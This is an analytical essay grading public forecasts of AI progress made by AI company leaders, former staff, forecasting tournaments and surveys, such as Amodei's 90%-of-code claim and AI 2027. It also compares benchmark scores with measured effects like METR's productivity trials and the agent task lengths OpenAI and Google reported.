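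Developers have published few predictions, so their record is hard to grade. OpenAI registered its HumanEval forecasts before GPT-4's training ended but published them only with the results, and Meta and Anthropic also published each forecast in the same paper as its outcome. Readers can't tell how many other predictions failed and were never published. OpenAI did admit that its forecast was wrong for the easiest HumanEval problems, which counts in its favour, but one disclosed miss isn't enough to estimate how often predictions failed overall.

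OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before large training runs, and hoped that this would become a common goal in the field. Outsiders would need a dated copy of such predictions to score them. The copy could leave out the model's design and training data, since a benchmark, a range of scores and a probability are enough for grading.

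## Public predictions by the heads and former staff of AI companies

AI companies have published few formal forecasts, but their leaders often predict progress in interviews, essays and social media posts. These predictions are harder to score than OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss, because few include a probability and most describe the predicted event only vaguely. But unlike the loss forecast, they were public before the outcome.

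To avoid favoring failures or successes, the table includes only statements that meet set criteria. Each was made in 2024 or later by a company that trains leading language models, or by its head at the time, and gives a time by which AI would have some ability or be doing some kind of work. The table excludes predictions about jobs, revenue and product launches. The ten statements are among the best known that meet these criteria, and bold claims get more publicity than careful ones, so the share that came true is not an estimate of how accurate company leaders are in general.

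| Date | Who | Wording | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Elon Musk, xAI | AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| December 2024 | Sundar Pichai, Google | "the progress is going to get harder" in 2025 | End of 2025 | Wrong if he meant slower |
| January 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI agents may "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | Missed, or true only at some companies |
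| March 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed; true at Anthropic 8 to 14 months late |
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all" code | March 2026 | Missed |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Open |
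| March 2025 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Movement towards human-level AI "over the next five to 10 years" | 2030 to 2035 | Open |
| June 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2026 "will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights" | End of 2026 | Hit |
| October 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026" | September 2026 | Unclear; the goal came with no public test |
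| Mid-2026 | Anthropic | "tasks that take a skilled person days could come into range this year" | End of 2026 | Hit |

### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei made his best-known prediction at the Council on Foreign Relations. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, reported it that week as a claim about all the code anyone produces, and on that reading it clearly failed. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, gave the prediction an F when The Information asked it for a grade at the end of the six months the prediction covered.

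About seven months after the prediction, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies Anthropic worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams, but not uniformly. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that had spoken to Anthropic employees, estimates that AI was then writing more like 50% of the company's code.

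The answer depends on which code one counts:

| Which code | Share written by AI, about October 2025 | When it reached 90% |
|---|---|---|
| A minority of teams at Anthropic | around 90% | by October 2025 |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | probably closer to 90% than to 50% | unclear |
| Code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase | around 50% | between May and October 2026 |
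| All professional software | well below 90% | no evidence that it has |

The dates for merged code come from Anthropic. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The 90% figure appears in LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an article about Anthropic's October filing to go public. Amodei had predicted 90% within three to six months, so even at his own company it took about 14 to 20 months. Redwood Research's estimate of 9 to 15 months was probably a little too early as well.

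Amodei gave no probability, but Redwood Research reads "three to six months" as a median of about four and a half months, which implies roughly a 65% chance within six months. At 65%, his Brier score is 0.42 and his log score is 1.05. Both are worse than a 50% forecast would have scored, but much better than the XPT superforecasters' 0.955 and 3.77 for their Mathematical Olympiad forecast. One miss at 65% is weak evidence of overconfidence. Redwood Research was more troubled by Amodei's claim that the prediction had come true.

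His prediction for March 2026 was more hedged. He said that AI "may" be writing essentially all of the code by then, though people often repeat the remark without "may". This hadn't happened at Anthropic two months after the deadline, when Claude's share of the code was still somewhere above 80%, but "may" is compatible with a probability well under 50%.

### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

Anthropic's prediction about "powerful AI" matters more and is more fully defined than most. The company made it in a submission to the White House science office, and took the term from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay Amodei published in 2024. Powerful AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could work alone for days or weeks on anything a person can do at a computer, and a company could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

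Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes a test of Anthropic's prediction. Under this test, powerful AI should be able to advance AI research with virtually no human help, do the remote part of scientific research at most individual companies, and do the great majority of remote office jobs. The prediction has failed if AI systems are obviously incapable of all three by the start of July 2027.

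In late 2025 the author gave Anthropic's prediction a 6% chance, and assumed Anthropic meant about 50%. If powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, the log scores, where lower is better, will be 0.06 for the author and 0.69 for Anthropic. If it does, they will be 2.81 and 0.69. Only the author risks a very poor score, because a 50% forecast, if that is what Anthropic meant, scores the same either way.

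Anthropic published no intermediate predictions, so Redwood Research worked backwards from March 2027 to estimate what progress would have to look like along the way:

| Date | Engineering tasks that AI completes more often than not | Speed-up of research engineers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | one day | 1.8 times |
| June 2026 | two weeks | almost 3 times |
| September 2026 | many months | about 5 times |
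| December 2026 | virtually all research engineering | full automation |

To compare this schedule with METR's measurements, the author suggested halving METR's 50% time horizon, because real engineering inside a company is messier than METR's tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff were using in March 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Half of that is at least eight hours, or one working day, so progress was on schedule for the first milestone. In a poll that month, the median of 130 Anthropic research staff estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, but even half the staff's estimate would have met the predicted factor of 1.8.

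The schedule then calls for much faster progress. Two weeks of work is about 80 hours, which would correspond to a METR horizon of 160 hours by June. Cotra had raised her forecast sharply, but guessed only that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. METR also found in November that models still did worse on work that called for judgement, and Anthropic reports the same weakness in how Claude chooses research goals. Powerful AI by early 2027 now looks unlikely, but more likely than when the author put it at 6%. The author relied on METR's older trend, which implied a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours at the end of 2026, but METR reported both by May.

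Amodei's date seems to have moved, though he doesn't present this as a revision. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026), he writes that powerful AI is likely if scaling laws hold for "a year or two longer", which suggests a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Jack Clark, another Anthropic founder, made a bolder claim in *Import AI 477* (Clark, October 2026). He writes that the world is evidently in the early stages of the singularity, usually understood as a period when people can no longer control or predict AI progress. His claim can't be scored because he gives no date or test for it.

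### Predictions from OpenAI, Google and xAI

Altman's January 2025 prediction that the first AI agents might join the workforce raises the same problem of scope as Amodei's about code. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), part of a website that grades well-known predictions, counts it as a miss. That seems right for most companies. At Anthropic, however, code output per engineer began to climb in 2025, and by the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that lines of code overstate the gain. Still, Altman referred only to the *first* agents, so a lenient grader could accept their use at AI companies as enough.

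His June 2025 prediction of "novel insights" is the most clearly correct one in the table. An OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May 2026, and by October, as Todd notes, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Proving a long-standing open problem is a fair reading of what he predicted, even if these proofs arguably recombined known ideas. The selection rule excludes Eric Schmidt, who no longer ran Google when he predicted progress in mathematics in July 2025, but his prediction was also correct.

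The research intern was a goal, and Altman warned that OpenAI might completely fail to reach it. Missing it would not show that he was overconfident, because a company can sensibly set a goal it will probably miss. Whether OpenAI meets the goal also depends on what counts as an "intern". By mid-2026, according to Anthropic, Claude could match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, while people still chose the problems. Many laboratories would call that an intern's job, but a stricter grader would want a system that could work on a project for months and learn from it.

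Musk's prediction was more clearly wrong. No AI system at the end of 2025 was better than every person at everything, and the best ones still got more than half of the FrontierMath problems wrong. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), an anonymous scorecard, reports that Musk has forecast human-level AI within the next year for several years running, moving the date later each January.

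Leaders have also underestimated progress. In December 2024, when many people in the industry thought that training ever larger models was bringing smaller gains, Pichai said that progress would get harder and that the low-hanging fruit was gone. That month OpenAI announced o3, and in 2025 METR's time horizons grew faster than they had before 2024. Pichai may have been right that progress would get harder, since it can still speed up if companies increase their spending enough, but anyone who took his remark as a forecast of slower progress would have been badly wrong.

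Hassabis's prediction of five to ten years can't prove too optimistic until 2035, though it could prove too slow long before then. AI Forecast Ledger also lists as pending a forecast by Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, that human-level AI is about a decade away. Few of the most cautious predictions have been graded because they have the latest deadlines.

### Kokotajlo's and Aschenbrenner's forecasts

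Daniel Kokotajlo and Leopold Aschenbrenner both left OpenAI in 2024. Unlike most company heads, they set out their reasoning at length, which makes their forecasts easier to check. Kokotajlo wrote his first major forecast before he joined the company, so it counts as an outsider's.

Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story, in August 2021, when GPT-3 was still OpenAI's largest language model. He expected chatbots to become popular, companies to link many calls to a language model into larger systems, and capable AI assistants to arrive in 2026. He also guessed that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 operations. Llama 3, one of the largest that year, used 3.8 × 10^25. Some of his dates were too late. He expected expert-level play at Diplomacy, a board game that depends on negotiation, in 2025, but Meta's Cicero system ranked in the top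 10% of players in an online league in 2022.

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He argued that AI had gone from the level of a preschooler with GPT-2 to that of a bright secondary-school student with GPT-4 in four years, and that the causes of this progress could produce a similar jump by 2027. He estimated that companies were increasing training compute by about half an order of magnitude a year, and that better algorithms were worth about the same again:

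$$10^{0.5}\times 10^{0.5}=10\text{ times a year}$$

He added "unhobbling" to this, his term for changes that let people use abilities a model already has, such as giving it tools or more time to reason. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, three months later. His central claim was that it was "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. That claim is still unresolved, and "strikingly plausible" could mean 30% or 70%. The AI Prophecy Index (2025) tracks 22 of his many smaller claims.

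### AI 2027 and its authors' grading

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional American company builds AI systems that outperform its best programmers by March 2027. The systems then speed up AI research so much that superhuman AI follows within the year.

Many readers took 2027 as the authors' best guess. It was closer to the mode, the single most likely date, and for an event that could happen soon but might take decades, the mode comes earlier than the median. For a lognormal distribution with a median wait of $m$ years and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in the natural log, the most likely wait is

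$$m\,e^{-\sigma^2}$$

Lifland's median date for the superhuman programmer was 2030. If that meant the middle of the year, his median wait was about 5.2 years. With an illustrative standard deviation of 1, the most likely wait would be 1.9 years, which ends in March 2027. Someone could therefore give 2030 as the median and March 2027 as the most likely date, and the scenario's deadline could pass without making that median wrong.

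The authors have since compared the scenario with events and estimate that AI is progressing at roughly 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. At 75%, twelve months in the scenario would take sixteen months in reality. They calculate that at this speed, an AI system that could replace a company's programmers would arrive in mid-2027. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

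The authors found that the scenario's chapter on early 2026, about the automation of coding, matched events closely. The chapter on mid-2026 was less accurate. China has not merged its leading AI projects as it does in the story, and public concern about AI has grown much less than they predicted, at least in the survey they used. They also think they overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research when the story began. The scenario underestimated revenue growth. It had the largest AI company earning \$38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around \$65 billion.

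The people who wrote the forecast also graded it, and they give the grade as a range because it depends on which measures they include and how they combine them. They have also dropped some expired predictions, such as those about benchmarks in mid-2025, from the latest comparison. Their method has an advantage over a list of hits and misses, because an estimate of pace is still useful when a forecast is a few months behind.

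FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks researchers and executives who have given at least two precise forecasts. It shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecast dates later during 2025 and earlier in the first months of 2026. Amodei, the Metaculus crowd and the forecaster Peter Wildeford also moved theirs later in 2025, and everyone who changed a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

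Forecasters can reasonably change their minds, but a calibrated forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her next change, because she could then make it immediately. Many people moved their forecasts later at about the same time, shortly before a year of fast progress. This suggests that they gave too much weight to the most recent few months, as forecasters of FrontierMath did after o3.

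### When a late arrival counts as a miss

In October 2026 Todd compared how well different groups had forecast progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. For the most part, only company leaders overestimated it, and only slightly. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that what leaders say will happen in six months tends to happen in six to 18 months.

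AI company leaders have a far worse record in public ledgers of AI predictions. In March 2026, Intelligibberish counted no predictions that had fully come true. On AI Forecast Ledger, only one of the five settled predictions came true. Three of the five were made by heads of AI companies (Altman on agents, Amodei on code and Musk on human-level AI), and all three were wrong.

Most of the disagreement is over how to grade predictions that come true late. Under the strict rule stated in Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, a prediction is wrong if the event hasn't happened by the deadline, even if it happens the following month.

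The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) accepts only predictions that are false or still open, so it can never record a leader's correct prediction. AI Forecast Ledger lists only one correct prediction, Olympiad gold by 2025, and credits it to Eliezer Yudkowsky. His forecast of at least 16% beat Christiano's, but it was not a prediction that the event would happen. Predictions with short deadlines settle first and tend to be the most aggressive, so a new ledger will make leaders look more reckless than they are.

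Dividing the time an event took by the time the forecaster allowed shows how far off the prediction was, which a yes-or-no grade does not. A ratio above 1 means that AI progress was slower than predicted.

| Forecast | Time allowed | Time taken | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: 90% of code, at Anthropic | up to 6 months | 14 to 20 months | 2.3 to 3.3 |
| *AI 2027*, overall pace | | | 1.1 to 1.4 |
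| LEAP experts: 75% on FrontierMath | about 5 years | about 1 year | 0.2 |
| AI researchers: solving an open mathematical problem | about 29 years | under 2 years | 0.06 |

Amodei's claim falls at or just beyond the slow end of Todd's range, and it would be slower still using his four-and-a-half-month midpoint instead of six months. He was wrong by a factor of about three, while the researchers were off by a factor of more than fifteen in the other direction. That supports the order of Todd's ranking, though "only a little" understates Amodei's error.

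Nobody can calculate the ratio until the predicted event happens, so it leaves out the worst overestimates. Musk's prediction has no ratio yet, and the lowest possible value rises every month that the event doesn't happen. Amodei's prediction also has no ratio when applied to all code rather than only Anthropic's code. Todd's figure of six to 18 months has the same bias if it rests mainly on claims that eventually came true.

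Allowing for lateness can also reward someone for repeating the same prediction. Suppose a company head says every January that human-level AI is one year away, and it arrives six years after he first said so. His six predictions took six, five, four, three, two and one years to come true. Under the strict rule, only the last was right. Under a rule that allows up to three times the stated wait, the last three were right.

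## Benchmark scores compared with effects in use

Most of the forecasts that proved too low were about test scores or mathematical proofs. Forecasters erred in both directions when they predicted how much money AI would earn, how much it would worry the public and how much time it would save at work.

### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, commissioned a set of forecasts about AI from Metaculus. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear outcomes, and Prieto (2023) checked the forecasts on those questions for bias in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. Some questions were about the best score on a benchmark, and others were about computing power, the number of new papers in a branch of machine learning, or economic figures such as the market value of technology companies.

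For each question, Prieto calculated where the outcome fell among the percentiles of the crowd's final forecast. If a crowd is well calibrated, outcomes should be spread evenly across the percentiles. The forecasts passed this test when all questions were pooled, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Benchmark scores were higher than the crowd expected, while computing power and paper counts were lower. The economic forecasts were slightly too high, but chance could explain the difference.

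The overestimates were large. When a forecast was too high, the outcome was more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th. If the crowd had been calibrated, four times as many outcomes would have fallen in the second range as in the first. About 30% of the forecasts did no better than assigning equal probability to every possible answer.

Prieto doubts that the indicators other than test scores measure AI's effects on the world, though the results are consistent with those effects lagging behind surprisingly fast progress on tests. One set of questions used the TOP500, a list of the fastest supercomputers. Most of those machines run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest have none of the chips that AI companies use for training. Another indicator, the number of papers posted over six months, may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Most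 of the questions also came due before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, when few people were using language models at work. Of the three kinds of indicator, only the economic figures come close to measuring AI's effects, and the crowd's forecasts of those figures showed no clear bias.

### Revenue and public concern

The AI Digest survey asked about effects more directly. The 421 respondents who came close on most benchmarks for 2025 also answered two questions about AI's place in the economy and in public opinion:

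| Question | Figure given to respondents | Median forecast | Result, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | \$4.7 billion | \$16 billion | \$30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or advancing technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Revenue was the only effect that forecasters underestimated. Only 58% of the respondents' 80% ranges contained the actual revenue, the lowest share for any survey question for which Epoch AI reports this figure.

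The survey asked for annualised revenue, which projects the current rate of income over a full year, but some respondents may have forecast the total for 2025 instead. Epoch AI doubts that many did. Of the 33 who explained their answers, nine clearly meant annualised revenue and two clearly meant the full-year total. A larger source of error was the low starting figure, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, which also misled Cotra. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about \$22 billion from the correct starting figure of \$6.4 billion. Correcting the starting figure removes about half of the error on a log scale. The rest comes from underestimating growth, since revenue rose 4.8 times in a year.

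Public concern rose much less than respondents expected. A few forecast more than 5% because they thought job losses and safety fears would make more people name AI as a top national concern. The actual figure, 0.6%, is only six people in a poll of 1,000, and it varies with the months included in the average. But 2% would be 20 people, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Epoch AI's analyst suspects that many respondents simply picked a low round number.

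The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has written that models are becoming more impressive as fast as optimists predict, but more useful only at the rate sceptics predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports him, with revenue as a possible counterexample. However, a company may pay for AI tools for some time before it knows whether they save any work.

### METR's productivity trial

METR tested this directly in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 16 programmers. They had worked on their projects, most of which were large and widely used, for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, with an average length of about two hours. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmer could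 use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

METR asked economists, machine-learning experts and the programmers themselves to predict the effect. The last column shows the time the jobs took with AI divided by the time implied by each group's prediction.

| Who | Predicted change in working time | Actual time divided by predicted time |
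|---|---|---|
| Economists | −39% | 1.95 |
| Machine-learning experts | −38% | 1.92 |
| Programmers, before the trial | −24% | 1.57 |
| Programmers, after the trial | −20% | 1.49 |
| **Measured result** | **+19%** | |

AI made the programmers slower. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 39% more time, so it barely excludes zero effect, but every group's prediction falls well outside it.

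Of these results, the programmers' second estimate gives the most reason to doubt surveys. They had just done the work, and they still believed that AI had saved them a fifth of their time. Anthropic's research staff may be right that Claude Mythos made them about four times as productive, but a poll is weak evidence for it.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already solve more than 60% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, but a change to a real project has to pass tests and also meet the maintainers' standards for style, documentation and much else that is unwritten. The programmers knew their code very well, so they needed less help. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time reading and rejecting the rest. METR warned against applying the result to programmers in general. A beginner, or an expert working on an unfamiliar project, might well have been faster with the same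 tools.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. It included 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new programmers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some jobs because they did not want to do them without AI, and those are likely to be the jobs where AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from \$150 to \$50 an hour, which changed who took part. Some programmers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each job took. METR believes AI sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it can't say by how much. It has also tried using transcripts of agents'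 work to estimate the time saved (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026).

The programmers' original forecast of 24% is well inside the second trial's interval for the returning group, so they may have been right about the direction but a year early. However, they were forecasting the effect of tools that already existed, which makes this a worse mistake than it would be for tools that nobody had built.

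Faster programming also does not necessarily produce better software. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, observes that many companies and teams now have AI write nearly all their code, and that a year earlier people had expected this to make software output grow enormously and programmers obsolete. He writes that teams do release software moderately faster, but that it remains unclear whether users are better off. Amodei's forecast about code could therefore come true everywhere without the consequences many people expected.

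### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

People turn METR's time horizons into claims about work more often than any other benchmark result. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project has called them the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that such extrapolations greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice.

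Naam converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the time horizon that METR would be expected to measure. He compares this with the length of real task that agents complete 80% of the time, using figures that OpenAI and Google have released on their own staff's use of AI agents. For the same models, the converted horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* are more than 110 times as long as either company's figure. For the best models of 1 September 2026, Naam's conversion gives 26.7 hours, which he calculates is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

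Part of this gap comes from the conversion, since METR did not measure the 26.7-hour figure. The longest 80% horizon METR had published by May was 3 hours 6 minutes, which is still about 15 times OpenAI's internal figure.

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) draws its data from real requests by OpenAI's researchers. An AI classifier reads the record of each session, estimates how long the task would have taken a person and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out sessions with an uncertain outcome. Success rates rose between January and July, but people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours.

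In November OpenAI published a second report under the same main title, with a revised method. The first two rows below give the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention, from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last two rows are a rough calculation from those shares. It treats tasks in the two bands as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the geometric midpoints) and draws METR's straight line in log-odds through the two points.

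| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The implied 80% horizon for October is close to the 12 minutes Naam used in his ratio, so his low figure looks sound. But his claim that real-world horizons are growing far more slowly than forecast depends on the success rate used. The 80% horizon has hardly moved since March, while the 50% horizon has grown about 2.6-fold in seven months. That is a doubling roughly every five months, not much slower than METR's recent trend. Both 80% figures lie far outside the two bands, so they are less certain than the 50% figures.

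The 80% horizon could also stay low for reasons that have little to do with ability. Some real requests may be impossible, a problem that critics raised and Naam addresses in an addendum. If 15% of requests were impossible as stated, an agent would need to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Far fewer of METR's tasks are impossible, because METR checks that people can do most of them.

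The main reply to Naam is that the two measures count different things, starting with human time. METR describes a two-hour task as one that would take someone with little or no prior context, such as a new hire, two hours, but OpenAI's researchers already know their own projects. In METR's original time-horizon study, from 2025, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to resolve a handful of real issues. A difference of that size could account for much of a 33-fold gap if OpenAI's classifier estimates how long an experienced researcher would take.

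The tasks also differ, since METR's are mostly self-contained and have a clear test of success, while researchers give agents whatever work needs doing that day. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on 79% of requests to watch a training run for problems, but on only 25% of requests to write the code that runs finished models. Researchers may also give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which would hide part of the improvement. OpenAI cautions that the figures don't isolate changes in capability. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude, so a low figure for one kind of real work doesn't contradict its measurements.

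Naam's criticism is stronger against the people who use those measurements to predict when AI will automate research. They are predicting an effect, and the companies' data are more direct evidence of it than a benchmark is. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, although agents are automating parts of it. Anthropic, which has published less detail, may be further ahead. Newsroom America describes a heavily redacted METR study from November that found AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

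### Score or effect

A grader should therefore record whether a forecast was about a score or an effect, and which measurement decides it, before calling it right or wrong. The forecast "AI agents will do day-long tasks by the end of 2026" is already right if it refers to METR's 50% time horizon. If it means that a researcher can hand over a day's work and expect it to be finished, it had not yet come true at OpenAI in October, when agents completed about a third of the four-to-eight-hour tasks without help.

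The same distinction applies to Altman's goal of an automated research intern by September 2026. OpenAI announced that month that it had reached the goal, and defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An intern under that definition may need help along the way, so the announcement is consistent with OpenAI's own success rates. Someone who had expected an intern to work unsupervised would grade the goal as missed. If a forecaster never said which kind of intern she meant, it is fair to publish both grades.

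## Whether developers were better calibrated than outsiders

In Todd's comparison, company leaders came closest to the actual pace of progress, but the groups had mostly answered different questions. For example, Amodei predicted how much code AI would write within months, while the researchers in Grace's survey predicted when AI would solve an open mathematical problem. Comparing the groups' calibration requires probabilities that developers and outsiders gave for the same question at about the same time, and a known outcome. None of the closest comparisons meets all of these conditions.

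| Comparison | Same question | Same time | Both gave probabilities | Current developer staff | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry staff and other experts in LEAP | yes | yes | yes | some | mostly not |
| AI Futures Project staff and others in the AI Digest survey | yes | within two months | partly | no | yes |
| Christiano and Yudkowsky on Olympiad gold | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
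| The heads of Google DeepMind and the Clay institute on the Millennium problems | roughly | five months apart | no | yes | yes |
| Anthropic and Cotra on AI that outperforms top experts | roughly | ten months apart | only Cotra | yes | no |

### Industry staff in the LEAP panel

LEAP has the best design for this comparison because its members answer the same questions in the same month and can win prizes for accuracy. Murphy and colleagues compared the panel's four groups of experts two at a time, on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. The excess is hard to interpret because many comparisons involve the same people answering closely related questions. Murphy's team considers the result similar to chance.

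This counts against the common belief that people in the AI industry expect faster progress than economists do. It is weaker evidence about developers, because only 20 of the 76 industry members work at the five leading companies. By a rough calculation, a comparison of those 20 with the other 319 experts would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about as large as the gap between the median expert and the median superforecaster on driverless taxis. The median expert expected these taxis to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected 8%.

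Experts and superforecasters disagreed more often, with superforecasters expecting significantly less progress on 26% of the forecasts and more on only 4%. The XPT's experts also tended to expect faster progress than its superforecasters and were closer to the truth on AI, but both comparisons are mainly between two groups of outsiders. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare the accuracy of LEAP's groups as questions resolve. Its summary of the spring 2026 survey gives a single median for all the experts.

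### The AI Futures Project's staff

Three people from the AI Futures Project entered the AI Digest survey for 2025 under their own names and came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Their results are weak evidence in favour of insiders, even though the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. He left in mid-2024, months before the survey, and the AI Futures Project describes his OpenAI job as governance research on scenario planning. Thomas Larsen had run an AI policy group and worked on safety research at a non-profit institute. Jonas Vollmer is a venture capitalist whose firm invested early in Anthropic, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

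The overall ranking also mixes people who answered before OpenAI announced o3 with people who answered afterwards. The AI Futures Project gives its staff's ranks within each period as well, and readers can use these to work out the ranks of two prominent outsiders, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford.

| Forecaster | Overall rank | Answered | Rank within the same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra | 3rd | before o3 | 1st or 2nd of 138 |
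| Jonas Vollmer | 10th | after o3 | 8th of 275 |
| Peter Wildeford | 14th | after o3 | 12th of 275 |
| Thomas Larsen | 16th | after o3 | 14th of 275 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 41st | before o3 | 8th of 138 |

All five staff members the project named finished in the top 6% of the people who had seen the same news, and the one who had worked for a developer did no better than the rest. The project named only staff who agreed to have their forecasts shown, so someone who did badly could have opted out. Eli Lifland kept his own result anonymous because he chose the scoring method and decided how the questions resolved.

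Compared with other respondents, the three did best on Cybench and public concern about AI. They did worst where they overestimated progress, which was on SWE-bench Verified for Vollmer and RE-Bench for the other two. A few months later, their project had instead underestimated progress. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote that AI coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Both had put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at about 5.5 months. Kokotajlo shortened this to 4 months and Lifland, who has never worked for a leading developer, to 4.5. Their new estimates imply that the time horizon grows 8-fold and 6.3-fold a year, respectively, a small difference given how uncertain METR's measurements are.

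### Forecasts about famous mathematical problems

In 2022, Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on whether AI would win Olympiad gold. Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021, while Yudkowsky has never worked for a developer. Christiano's forecast scored worse, but this is only one question.

A current developer did better on the Millennium problems. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of them, within "a year or year and a half". People later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem. That June the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute said that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious on any of them. OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes in September 2026, about two months after Hassabis's latest date. His timing was nearly right, but as far as the public record shows, he was wrong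 to expect that his own company's AI would solve it.

Among LEAP's experts, those who gave AI a high chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040 cited his claim more often than any other reason, according to Murphy and colleagues. Most of those who gave a low chance didn't mention it, and a few dismissed it as corporate talk. The outsiders who took his claim seriously made the better forecast on this question.

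The last pair of forecasts in the table is still unresolved. Anthropic gave no probability for its prediction of powerful AI by early 2027. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a 5% chance that by the end of 2026 an AI system would outperform the world's leading expert in every field, at similar cost and speed. She gave a 10% chance of near-complete automation of AI research, where the leading company could dismiss its whole technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. These milestones only resemble Anthropic's, so the two forecasts will be only loosely comparable even after their deadlines pass.

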